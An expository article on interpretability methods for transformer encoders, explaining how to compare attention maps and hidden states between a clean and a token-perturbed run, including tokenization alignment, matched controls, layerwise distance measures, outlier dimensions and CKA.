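# Comparing attention maps and hidden states to explain why a transformer encoder's representation shifts when tokens change

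## What an encoder computes and what there is to explain

A transformer encoder is a neural network that takes a text and returns a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Most applications then reduce these vectors to a single vector for the whole text, called its embedding, so that a program can compare texts by comparing their embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

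Search engines rank documents by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. Clustering tools group texts whose embeddings are close together, and many text classifiers, such as those for sentiment or toxic prompts, take the embedding as input. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the encoder ModernBERT, noted that encoder-based retrieval models made up over half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public model repository. Large language models have not displaced encoders, and *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) still describes them as the backbone of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds documents for a language model to work from.

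Such systems rely on similar texts getting similar embeddings, but small edits sometimes break this pattern. Yüksel, in *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces*, gives examples from a contest to guess a hidden instruction, where each guess was scored by the cube of the cosine similarity between its Sentence-T5 embedding and the instruction's. For the instruction "Convert this text into a sea shanty", replacing "Convert" with "Transform" gave a score of 0.97, and removing "sea" gave 0.90. Cubing exaggerates that gap, since the cosines themselves are about 0.99 and 0.97. A more serious problem is that "Convert this text into a song" scored 0.64, barely higher than "Make this text better" at 0.62.

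Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, found a stranger effect in the same model. Adding the Romanian word "lucrarea" several times to one sentence of a pair pulls the pair's similarity toward about 0.8, while adding "and" as often has much less effect. They found hundreds of other "sticky tokens" across 40 models. The puzzle is why tokens with no bearing on either sentence have this effect.

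One way to explain such a shift is to run the model on the original text (the clean run), run it again with one or more tokens changed (the perturbed run), and compare its internal computations. Both runs use the same learned weights, so if dropout (the random zeroing of values during training) is off, every difference between the runs comes from the changed tokens.

### One sentence, step by step

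The example sentence here is "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." It comes from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), which introduced T5, the model whose encoder Sentence-T5 reuses. T5's tokenizer gives each word in this sentence its own token, so with the full stop and an end-of-text marker there are n = 12 positions. Rarer words are split into several tokens because the vocabulary is finite. It has about 32,000 entries in T5 and 30,000 in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the encoder that set the pattern for most later ones. The perturbed run uses the same sentence with "next" in place of "last", so the two inputs differ only at position 9.

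The model looks up each token's input embedding, a vector of d numbers (d = 768 in the smaller BERT), in a learned table. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the model also needs information about position. BERT adds a learned vector for each position to the input embedding. T5 instead adds a learned number to each attention score, and this number depends only on how far apart the two positions are. The choice makes no difference for the swap of "last" and "next". If the edit had inserted a word, every later token would have moved along by one, which would have changed those tokens' input embeddings in BERT but not in T5.

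The sentence then passes through L layers (12 in the smaller BERT). The hidden state $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector the model holds for position i after layer ℓ, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the input embedding. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Let X be the matrix whose row $x_i$ is the vector that the block receives for position i. A head multiplies X by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector for every position:

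$$Q = XW^Q,\qquad K = XW^K,\qquad V = XW^V$$

Queries and keys have $d_k$ components and value vectors $d_v$, commonly 64 each. The head then computes the formula that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave for what they named scaled dot-product attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

It is easier to follow one position at a time. The score between positions i and j is $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$, the match between i's query and j's key. (Without the division, scores grow with $d_k$ and the softmax saturates.) The softmax turns the scores of position i into weights:

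$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The matrix A is the head's attention map. Row i contains the attention weights from position i to all positions, which sum to 1. Column j contains the weights from all positions to position j, called its received attention, which can sum to anything from nearly 0 to nearly n.

Since each row of attention weights must sum to 1, changing the score at one position changes the weights on all the others. For example, suppose that "week" has a score of 2 with "party", 1 with itself and 0 with "last", and ignore the other positions. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If "next" replaces "last" and has a score of 2, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The weight on "party" drops by more than a third, although the queries and keys of "party" and "week" have not changed.

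The head next takes the weighted sum of value vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. The block concatenates these sums from all its heads and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, $W^O$. That is the same as giving each head a its own slice of the matrix, $W^O_a$, and adding up the results, so one can speak of the head output of a single head:

$$u_i^{a} = \Big(\sum_{j} A^{a}_{ij}\, v^{a}_j\Big) W^O_a$$

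The attention block adds the sum of the head outputs to the hidden state through a residual connection. The feed-forward block adds its own output in the same way. It is a small two-layer network, $\max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$ in the original design. The model applies it to each position separately, so information from the changed word at position 9 can reach "Thank" only through an attention head.

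Layer normalization keeps the numbers in range. It subtracts from a vector the mean of its components, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift (T5 only rescales). Models differ in where they put it. Vaswani and colleagues normalized after each addition, and BERT follows them almost exactly; T5 and ModernBERT normalize the input of each block and leave the running sum alone. This matters a good deal for comparing two runs, because with the T5 arrangement the last hidden state is a plain sum,

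$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{a} u_i^{(\ell,a)} + f_i^{(\ell)}\Big),$$

where $f_i^{(\ell)}$ is the feed-forward result in layer ℓ, and a final normalization usually follows. The difference between the two runs at position i is then the sum of the differences in the terms, and an analyst can ask how much each head contributed. In BERT, each normalization rescales everything that has built up so far, and the bookkeeping is only approximate.

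Pooling turns the n last hidden states into one embedding. Two common rules are to average over all positions or to take the hidden state of the first position alone, where BERT's tokenizer puts a special classification token. In *Sentence-T5*, Ni, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2021) tried both on T5's encoder before any further training and compared the resulting similarities with human judgements on seven datasets. The average correlation, on a scale to 100, was 56 for averaging and 10 for the first position. T5 has no classification token, so its first position is the first word. Sentence-T5 therefore averages, then applies a linear projection and scales the result to length 1.

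The pooling rule decides how a changed token can get into the embedding at all. Write Δ for "perturbed minus clean". Under averaging, and before the projection,

$$\Delta e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta h_i^{(L)},$$

so the changed word's own hidden state enters with a weight of one twelfth, and a big shift needs either a very large change there or changes at other positions that add up. If the embedding is the first position's hidden state, the word at position 9 has no direct share in it, and the whole effect has to arrive through attention.

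### How far a changed token reaches

In an encoder, every position can attend to every other, both before and after it. The weighted sum for "Thank" in the first layer already includes the value vector of "last" or "next", because softmax weights are never exactly zero. So all twelve hidden states usually differ at least slightly between the runs from layer 1 on.

A decoder, the design behind GPT and most chatbots, sets $A_{ij}$ to zero whenever j > i, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. If a decoder processed the same two sentences, positions 1 to 8 would hold identical hidden states in both runs at every layer, and only "last" or "next" and the three positions after it could differ. Decoders otherwise work much like encoders, so findings about decoders are suggestive for encoders. They still need checking in encoders, because a changed token can affect fewer positions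 in a decoder.

Newer encoders restrict attention to run faster. In ModernBERT, only every third layer uses global attention, and in the others each position attends within a sliding window of 128 tokens. UltraBERT alternates in a similar way. The restriction has no effect on a twelve-token sentence, which fits inside the window, but in a long document a changed word can affect distant positions only through the global layers or through several local layers in succession.

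### Three questions about the two runs

Even the short sentence produces a lot of numbers. A model with BERT's smaller dimensions has 12 layers of 12 heads, hence 144 attention maps of 144 weights each, and over 110,000 numbers in its hidden states after the input. Nearly all of them change when "last" becomes "next". An explanation has to pick out the few that matter, and the work divides into three questions:

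1. Where in the network do the two runs part, meaning at which layers and positions does the difference become large?
2. By what route does the change travel from the edited token to the embedding: through altered attention weights, through altered value vectors, or through the feed-forward blocks?
3. Which of the differences cause the shift in the embedding?

Careful measurement can largely locate the differences between two runs and describe the routes by which a token change may have shifted the representation, but it cannot establish which differences caused the shift. Suppose a head in layer 9 has a very different attention map in the perturbed run. That difference may contribute little to the shift. If the head moved its weight between positions whose value vectors are close to zero, as often happens with attention sinks (positions that receive much attention whatever the content),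 its output barely changes. Another head may add the opposite vector, or the head may push the hidden states at two positions in opposite directions, so that the changes cancel in the average. Conversely, a difference too small to stand out in an early layer may cause all the large ones after it.

Park and colleagues met the same difficulty when comparing whole models. They trained encoders with different masking ratios, the share of tokens that training hides for the model to guess. Encoders trained with higher ratios had better retrieval and a higher effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the embeddings actually use. They could not tell from this correlation whether the higher rank caused the improvement, so they kept the ratio at 6% and added a training term that raises the rank by spreading the vectors out. Retrieval improved, but less than with 50% masking, and classification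 got worse. The higher rank therefore seems to explain at most part of the improvement from more masking.

Researchers have long doubted that attention maps explain a model's predictions. In *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of transformer failures, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) describe experiments in which researchers swapped in very different attention weights and got virtually the same prediction. Chen and colleagues compared attention to sticky and normal tokens layer by layer, but they called the analysis preliminary and offered their account of "lucrarea" as a conjecture.

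Testing a causal explanation requires an intervention. In the example, this means running the "next week" sentence through the encoder while replacing the output of the suspect head in layer 9 with its output for "last week". If the embedding moves back toward its "last week" value, that head's output carried part of the shift. If the embedding doesn't move, the altered attention map may be a by-product, or other heads may be carrying the same change. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires further interventions.

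## Choosing the perturbation and matching the two inputs

A difference between two runs is easiest to interpret when the inputs differ in only one respect, but few edits change only one thing. Replacing "last" with "next" in the example sentence comes close, because the length and every position stay the same and both sentences are ordinary English. Replacing it with "teapot" also makes the text unlike the encoder's training data, so part of the shift may come from the oddness of the sentence. Rare words pose a similar problem. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) found that replacing rare tokens in BERT, even with their nearest neighbours, moved the input embeddings more than replacing common ones.

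Other edits change more at once. Inserting "kindly" before "inviting" lengthens the sentence and shifts every later word. If "kindly" is one token, the weight of each existing position in an averaged embedding falls from 1/12 to 1/13. The insertion also adds a term to the denominator of every softmax, which by itself lowers all the existing attention weights. Deletion does the reverse and may break the grammar. For example, deleting "party" leaves "to your last week". Replacing the word with BERT's mask token removes the word but keeps the length. Reordering keeps the same tokens but changes their positions and neighbours. The result is usually odd, though "Thank me for inviting you" is grammatical. A misspelling hardly changes the meaning for a human reader, but it often changes the token boundaries, the length and all the later positions.

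The word that an edit hits can matter as much as the type of edit. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), a BERT sentiment classifier scored 92.9 on correctly spelled sentences. One typo lowered the score to 69.0 when it fell on the word with the largest gradient (roughly, the word whose vector affects the classifier's loss most), but only to 91.7 when it fell on the word with the smallest.

### Clean baseline and matched control

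A control is a second edit that resembles the first in everything except the feature under study. The control for an inserted token is a different token at the same place, and the control for replaced tokens is random tokens at the same positions. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used random replacements in *How Perturbations Propagate* when they checked that adversarially chosen tokens disrupt GPT-2, a decoder, more than random ones do.

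Write e(x) for the embedding of the clean text, e(x′) for that of the perturbed text, and $\bar e_c$ for the average embedding over several controls. Then

$$e(x') - e(x) = \big[e(x') - \bar e_c\big] + \big[\bar e_c - e(x)\big].$$

On the right-hand side, $e(x') - \bar e_c$ is the shift this particular token adds to that of a typical edit at the same position, and $\bar e_c - e(x)$ is the shift from the typical edit itself. These two vectors may partly cancel, so their lengths need not add up to the length of the whole shift.

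Suppose the sentence with "kindly" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the clean sentence, and twenty other insertions at the same place give values between 0.95 and 0.97. Comparing the perturbed run with the clean one will still show many altered attention maps. These are real effects of the insertion, but nothing about "kindly" in particular needs explaining. An analyst who compares "kindly" only with other insertions can miss the shift they all share, however large, because it drops out of the comparison. The analyst needs the clean run to explain why the embedding moved, and the controls to explain why one token moves it further than others. "Lucrarea" needs explaining only because "and", added as often, had much less effect.

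Random tokens are imperfect controls. A uniform draw from BERT's vocabulary will often return a rare name or a word fragment, which may disturb the sentence more than the edit under study and make that edit look mild. Matching the control token's frequency to that of the replacement token helps, as does drawing many controls, since each random token has some meaning of its own.

### A misspelled word in BERT's tokenizer

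BERT's tokenizer first splits the text at spaces. It then breaks any word missing from its vocabulary into pieces, taking the longest match from the left each time, and marks every piece that continues a word with "##". Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, show the output for the film review line "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". Its 12 words become 13 pieces, not counting the full stop and BERT's special markers, because "communicates" is split into "communicate" and "##s". With four words misspelled, the line has 17 pieces.

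Since the tokenizer handles each word separately, one can isolate a single error from their example. If only "rather" becomes "rathee", the input has 14 pieces:

| Position | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | something | rather | beautiful | about | human | nature | |
| Perturbed | something | rat | ##hee | beautiful | about | human | nature |

A program that subtracts hidden states position by position compares "beautiful" with "##hee", "about" with "beautiful", and so on to the end. It will report large differences at positions 10 to 13 regardless of the typo's effect, because it is comparing different tokens. In an attention map, both the rows and the columns are misaligned.

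The hidden states can't be subtracted directly because one run has 13 rows and the other has 14. Cutting both inputs to 13 tokens makes the sizes match, but it removes "nature" from the perturbed input and leaves every mismatch in the table above unchanged. Chan and colleagues cut their inputs to 128 tokens for the same reason, and they warn that this makes the sizes equal but does not align the tokens.

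Not every misspelling does this. When "and" becomes "abd" in the same film-review sentence, the other tokens keep their positions because "abd" is a single entry in BERT's vocabulary. In *Adv-BERT*, "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "##ness" and "##s", which keeps both pieces of the original word. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) gives this as a reason why BERT-based search models recover from some typos. Whole-word tokens are more easily lost. In *TokSuite* (2025), "doctor" is one token for multilingual BERT but "doctro" becomes "doc" and "##tro", and tokenizers that favour complete words tended to be affected more by such noise.

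### Ways to match the positions

The simplest remedy is to use only edits that keep the token count. The match is then exact, but the sample is skewed. Among misspellings, it includes cases like "abd" but excludes those that split a word into several tokens, which may well be the damaging ones. After a reordering, position 9 may hold a different word even if the counts are equal, so one has to follow each word to its new position.

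Character offsets, which many tokenizers report, show which characters each piece covers and work for any edit. Counting from 0, "rather" covers characters 53 to 58 in the clean text. In the perturbed text, "rat" covers 53 to 55 and "##hee" covers 56 to 58. "beautiful" covers 60 to 68 in both, so a program can pair its position in the clean run, 10, with its position in the perturbed run, 11. If the edit changes the number of characters, the program corrects all later offsets by the difference.

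That leaves "rather" matched to two pieces. The usual solution is to average the hidden states of "rat" and "##hee" and compare the result with the hidden state of "rather". For attention maps, one adds the two pieces' columns and averages their rows, so that each row still sums to 1.

Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces may itself affect the similarity being measured. In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) compared cosine similarities between correctly spelled words in BERT and three other models with similarity scores from WordNet, a lexical database. Averaging gave the best agreement overall, much better than keeping only the longest piece. But the cosine similarities also depended on splitting. Pairs of two split words had clearly higher cosine similarity than other pairs, and pairs with just one split word tended to have the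 lowest, although the WordNet scores had the same distribution in every group. A broken-up misspelling and its correct form are a pair with one split word, so the averaged vector may look distant partly because it is an average.

In the same experiments, similarities involving split words were worse in BERT's early layers than those of unsplit words, but improved faster, for most types of word. A gap between "rather" and "rathee" that narrows with depth could therefore mean that the encoder is combining the pieces of a split word, as it also does for correctly spelled words, rather than repairing the typo.

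Comparing only the unchanged words avoids this problem, at the price of ignoring the edited word's own share in the embedding. With average pooling one can work out what that leaves out. Let the clean run have n positions and the perturbed run n′, let U be the unchanged tokens, and let E and E′ be the edited word's tokens in the two runs. With h and h′ for last-layer hidden states,

$$\Delta e = \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{u\in U}(h'_u-h_u) + \Big(\frac{1}{n'}-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\sum_{u\in U}h_u + \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{j\in E'}h'_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in E}h_j .$$

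Comparing the unchanged words captures only the sum over $h'_u - h_u$. The sum over $h_u$ alone is pure dilution and is present even if no unchanged word's hidden state moves. The remaining terms come from the edited word. A large embedding shift with small changes in the unchanged words therefore points to dilution or the edited word, and comparing only the unchanged words would miss both.

### Controls for a misspelling

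A good control for a typo is the correctly spelled word split into the same number of pieces. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) used this control with decoders in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*. They compared "youneg", which their tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg", with "young" split into "y" and "oung". They looked for neurons (single values inside the feed-forward blocks) that were more active for the typo than for either the unsplit or the split correct spelling.

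The control removed the effect of the piece count, but the selected neurons were still not specific to typos. Switching them off in the smallest Gemma 2 model lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.73 on inputs with typos and from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean ones.

Deleting the word is another useful control, because it separates the effect of losing a word from the effect of adding misleading pieces. Kumar and colleagues think that the pieces mislead: the misspelling "natuee" becomes "nat", "##ue" and "##e", and no combination of these gives "nature". But losing the word may account for much of the damage in their results. They tested BERT on STS-B, a set of sentence pairs with similarity ratings, after changing 10% of the characters in the training and test texts, and the correlation with the ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.65. With a tokenizer that cuts only at spaces, every misspelled word becomes the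 same "unknown" token, so there are no misleading pieces, yet the correlation fell about as much, from 0.69 to 0.41. The comparison is rough because the second correlation started lower.

If replacing "rather" with "rathee" moves a single sentence's embedding further from the clean one than deleting "rather" does, the pieces of "rathee" are probably contributing to the shift, beyond the loss of "rather".

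### Changing only the token boundaries

Tsuji and colleagues could build their control because a vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same string into tokens. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vocabulary of single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The tokenizer always returns "revolution" as one token, the canonical tokenization. But the model also accepts "re", "v", "ol", "ution", or ten single letters, and the vocabulary allows nine versions in all. To use another version, an analyst passes its token IDs directly to the model.

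*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reasons that every version decodes to the same text, so any difference in the output comes from the segmentation. This is slightly too optimistic for a comparison of hidden states, because splitting text into more pieces also lengthens the input and moves the words that follow to later positions. Comparing two segmentations with the same number of pieces avoids this problem.

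Most of the evidence that token boundaries matter by themselves comes from decoders. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. Accuracy was 94.0% with canonical tokens, 29.8 points lower with random segmentations, and 6.1% when a search picked the most harmful segmentation for each question. Spelling questions are a hard case, though. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a larger Llama model's accuracy fell only from 81.4% to 79.5% with ten solved examples in its prompt. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) also found language models fairly robust to non-canonical tokens.

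A model's hidden states can change even when its answers are robust. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tracked the hidden state of a prompt's final token in OLMo-2 7B, another decoder, during training. The average displacement from resegmentation shrank in every layer they show except the last, but it did not disappear. Typos produced the same pattern. Training on varied segmentations reduces the effect further, and in *StochasTok* (2025) it brought the representations of a word's different tokenizations much closer together.

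Garí Soler and colleagues provide indirect evidence for encoders. When they split BERT's input words with FLOTA, a method that prefers the longest available pieces, agreement with the WordNet scores fell. FLOTA sometimes drops part of a word, which also changes the text, but agreement was lower than with BERT's own tokenizer even for pairs in which FLOTA dropped nothing. So some of the shift after a misspelling probably comes from the different split rather than the wrong letters.

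### Where an insertion lands

BERT's input embeddings depend on absolute position, so where a token is inserted determines how many of them change. Inserting a token directly after the classification token changes the input embeddings of all the original words before any attention takes place, whereas inserting it after the last word moves only the closing separator token.

Relative schemes such as T5's respond only to changes in the distance between tokens. ModernBERT uses another of this kind, rotary position embeddings, which rotate the components of each query and key by angles proportional to the position. With $R_i$ for the rotation at position i, *SeqPE* (2025) shows why a common shift by z makes no difference to the scores:

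$$R_i^{\top}R_j = R_{j-i} = R_{i+z}^{\top}R_{j+z}.$$

Inserting a token at the very start shifts all the original tokens together and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Inserting one just before the end marker changes only the distances to that marker. An insertion in the middle lengthens the distance between every pair of tokens on opposite sides of it. An insertion after the k-th of n tokens affects k(n − k) pairs. For the twelve-token sentence, that is 0 of the 66 pairs at the very start, 11 just before the end marker and 36 at the midpoint. Even when no distance changes, the hidden states still change because the new token receives attention and contributes its value vector.

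With absolute positions, one can test the position shift separately. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, added no words but gave the sentence later position numbers, such as 1, 102, 103 and so on. They kept the classification token at the start, because models did worse when it moved too. RoBERTa, an encoder, hardly suffered when it had to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, while BART and the decoders GPT-2 and OPT did much worse. After fine-tuning at one offset, however, all the models lost accuracy at others, RoBERTa included. (*SHAPE* (2021) tries to prevent such dependence by adding random offsets during training.)

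These are shifts of 100 positions or more, and Sinha and colleagues measured task performance, so it is unclear how far a shift of one position moves a hidden state. We can easily adapt their method to that question by running the clean sentence with a gap in its position numbers where the insertion would go. Any remaining difference between this run and the perturbed run comes from the inserted token, not the renumbering.

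The start of a text may affect its embedding more than later parts do, whatever position scheme the model uses. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared embeddings of whole texts with embeddings of their parts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, whose architecture is not public, the cosine similarity on one dataset was 0.87 with the beginning, 0.75 with the middle and 0.73 with the end. Writers often put the main point first, so this difference may partly reflect the texts. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) tests position more directly by inserting irrelevant text at the beginning, middle or end of the same document and comparing each new embedding with the original. Doing the same with a single token takes little compute and shows whether its effect comes from the token itself or from its position.

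The table gives a way of matching the runs, and a control, for each type of edit.

| Edit | What changes besides meaning | How to match the runs | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, same token count | How usual the text is | By position | Tokens of similar frequency at the same position |
| Misspelling or replacement, different token count | Boundaries, length, later positions | Character offsets; average the edited word's pieces and report it separately | The correct word in as many pieces; the text without the word |
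| Insertion | Length, later positions or distances | Character offsets, unchanged words only | Other tokens at the same place; clean text with a gap in its position numbers |
| Deletion | Length, later positions or distances, often grammar | Character offsets, unchanged words only | A mask token in the word's place |
| Reordering | Positions, neighbours, usually grammar | Follow each word to its new position | Another reordering of the same words |
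| New token boundaries only | Length, later positions | Average pieces into words | Another segmentation with as many pieces |

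## Measuring how far hidden states move at each layer

Once each position in the clean run is matched to one in the perturbed run, one can measure the distance between their hidden states at each layer. Plotting that distance against depth gives a layer profile, which helps show where the runs diverge. The choice of distance measure matters because the same two runs can give a rising profile with one measure and a falling profile with another.

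### Distances between two hidden states

Write h for the clean hidden state at some position and layer, and h′ for the perturbed one. Three common measures are the Euclidean distance D, the relative distance R, which divides D by the length of the clean state, and the cosine distance C:

$$D=\|h'-h\|,\qquad R=\frac{\|h'-h\|}{\|h\|},\qquad C=1-\frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

Euclidean distance does not adjust for the length of the hidden states. Relative distance does, but it does not distinguish a change in length from a change in direction, so stretching h by 10% and pushing it sideways by the same amount both give R = 0.1. Cosine distance measures only direction, so stretching h gives C = 0. This can hide a change that matters under average pooling, where a longer hidden state has more influence on the direction of the average. When h and h′ are equally long, C = R²/2, so a relative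 distance of 0.2 is a cosine distance of only 0.02, and small changes are hard to see in a cosine profile.

Suppose the Euclidean distance at some position grows from 2 in layer 3 to 6 in layer 9, while the length of the clean state grows from 10 to 40. The distance has tripled, but as a fraction of the clean state's length it has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15.

Absolute and relative distance suit different purposes. T5 and ModernBERT normalize the input of each block, so after normalization a difference of 6 between states of length 40 is smaller than a difference of 2 between states of length 10. Relative distance is therefore the better guide to how different the next layer's input is. Absolute differences are the right measure for adding up the contributions of heads and feed-forward blocks. In BERT, normalization stops lengths from building up, but its learned scale differs between layers,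 so the typical length can still vary.

### Changed position, unchanged positions and pooled vector

When "next" replaces "last" in the example sentence, the profile at position 9 starts at the distance between the two input embeddings. The other eleven positions start at zero and can only rise. Averaging all twelve distances mixes these two patterns. Suppose the distance at position 9 falls from 12 to 6 over some layers, while the distance at each other position rises from 0 to 1. The average rises from 1 to 1.42 even though the distance at the changed word has halved. Plotting the changed position separately from the unchanged ones is better.

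Neither plot shows how far the embedding moves. For that, one applies the model's pooling rule to the hidden states of each layer and compares the pooled vectors. If the rule is to take the first position, this is simply the profile of that position. If the rule is averaging and the token count is the same in both runs, then

$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i \Delta h_i\Big\|\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\|\Delta h_i\|,$$

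and the two sides are equal only when all the nonzero shifts point the same way. Twelve positions that each move by 1 in the same direction move the average by 1. If they move in twelve perpendicular directions, the average moves by only 0.29. Large shifts at many positions can therefore produce a small shift in the embedding. The model itself pools only the last layer, so the earlier points of a pooled profile are a diagnostic and correspond to nothing the encoder computes.

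### Outlier dimensions

The hidden states (100, 1, 2) and (100, 2, 1) have a dot product of 10,004 and a squared length of 10,005 each, so their cosine similarity is 0.9999. Without the first coordinate, they are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0.8.

| Measure | All three coordinates | Without the first |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Relative distance | 0.014 | 0.63 |
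| Cosine similarity | 0.9999 | 0.8 |

The first coordinate is the same in both states, so it cancels in the Euclidean distance. But it makes up nearly all of each state's length, which makes the relative and cosine distances tiny.

Real encoders have coordinates like this. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, wrote the cosine similarity as a sum with one term per coordinate,

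$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{u_k v_k}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layer 11 of BERT, a single coordinate out of 768 supplied 88% of the average cosine similarity. When they removed that coordinate and computed the similarities again, the new values explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. So one coordinate largely decided which tokens counted as similar. In layer 12 the new values explained 21%.

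They repeated the test with Euclidean distance, this time removing the coordinate with the highest variance. The remaining coordinates explained 99% of the variance in BERT's layer 12, though only 43% in layer 11. Euclidean distance probably does better because a large value shared by both states cancels, and only a coordinate that varies a lot can dominate. (For RoBERTa the paper prints identical figures for both measures at every layer, which looks like a copying error, so the BERT figures are safer here.)

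The remedy that worked best in their tests was standardization. For each layer, one computes the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of every coordinate over a large sample of ordinary text, and replaces $h_k$ with

$$z_k=\frac{h_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Both runs must use the same mean and standard deviation, since standardizing each run by its own statistics would remove part of the difference being measured. On four datasets of human word-similarity ratings, standardization made cosine similarity agree better with the ratings in every layer of the four models tested, except the early layers of BERT.

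Reporting only standardized distances would be a mistake, though. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero hardly changed the word predictions of GPT-2 (a decoder), but the mismatch between a coordinate's share of the cosine and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT's last layer, so BERT may well use its outlier. A search engine that compares raw embeddings also includes the outlier in every score, so the raw cosine is the quantity to explain for the embedding itself. For earlier layers, it makes sense to plot both raw and standardized distances. If the two profiles have different shapes, the difference comes from how the raw measure weights the coordinates.

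### A baseline of unrelated sentences

Anisotropy is the crowding of a model's vectors into a narrow range of directions, which gives unrelated texts a high cosine similarity. Its main cause is large coordinates that the vectors share. Timkey and van Schijndel found that two random tokens in BERT had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 for input embeddings, 0.38 in layer 6, 0.51 in layer 11 and 0.37 in layer 12. The scale of a cosine profile therefore changes from layer to layer.

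One can correct for this by dividing the cosine distance between the runs by the cosine distance between unrelated texts. With $\bar c^{(\ell)}$ for the average cosine similarity of unrelated pairs at layer ℓ,

$$B^{(\ell)}=\frac{1-\cos\!\big(h^{(\ell)},h'^{(\ell)}\big)}{1-\bar c^{(\ell)}}.$$

B is 0 for identical states and about 1 for states as far apart as those of unrelated texts. If the cosine similarity between the runs is 0.95 at some position in both layer 2 and layer 11 of BERT, where the random-token baselines are 0.22 and 0.51, B is 0.06 in layer 2 and 0.10 in layer 11. In the last layer of GPT-2, where the baseline is 0.885, the same similarity would give a B of 0.43.

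The baseline has to use the same kind of vector as the profile. For a pooled profile, it should compare unrelated sentences pooled in the same way. Averaging tends to cancel what distinguishes the tokens and keep what they share, so pooled vectors of unrelated sentences are usually more alike than random tokens are. If the profile tracks the first position, the baseline should compare first-position states from unrelated sentences. In layers 2 to 11 of RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between first-position states, against 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. A cosine similarity of 0.99 between clean and perturbed first-position states could therefore mean that they are as different as those of two unrelated texts.

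Standardization lowers the baseline, but the baseline is still needed. After just five coordinates were removed, random tokens still had average similarities of up to 0.25 across the four models. Euclidean distance can be adjusted the same way, by dividing it by the average distance between unrelated pairs.

### Comparing sets of states with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of hidden states. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing different networks, or different layers of one network. Let X be a matrix whose n rows are clean hidden states, and Y the matrix of their perturbed partners in the same order. After subtracting each column's mean from both matrices, linear CKA is

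$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of clean states, and $YY^{\top}$ does the same for the perturbed ones. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these two matrices. It runs from 0 to 1, and is 1 when the two sets have the same internal pattern of similarities up to scale.

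CKA is undefined for a single pair of states, because subtracting the mean from one row leaves zero. With two rows it is always 1, because centering puts the two points opposite each other. The rows can be the positions of one sentence or the pooled vectors of many sentences, and anyone reporting CKA should state which they used.

Rotating all the states in a set, scaling them uniformly or adding the same vector to each does not change CKA. Ignoring these changes makes sense when comparing two separately trained networks, whose coordinates have no common meaning. But the clean and perturbed runs share all their weights, so a rotation or common shift is a real change, and missing it is a serious limitation when explaining why an embedding shifted. For example, if a perturbation adds the same vector to all twelve hidden states, CKA over the positions is exactly 1, while the average-pooled embedding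 moves by that vector.

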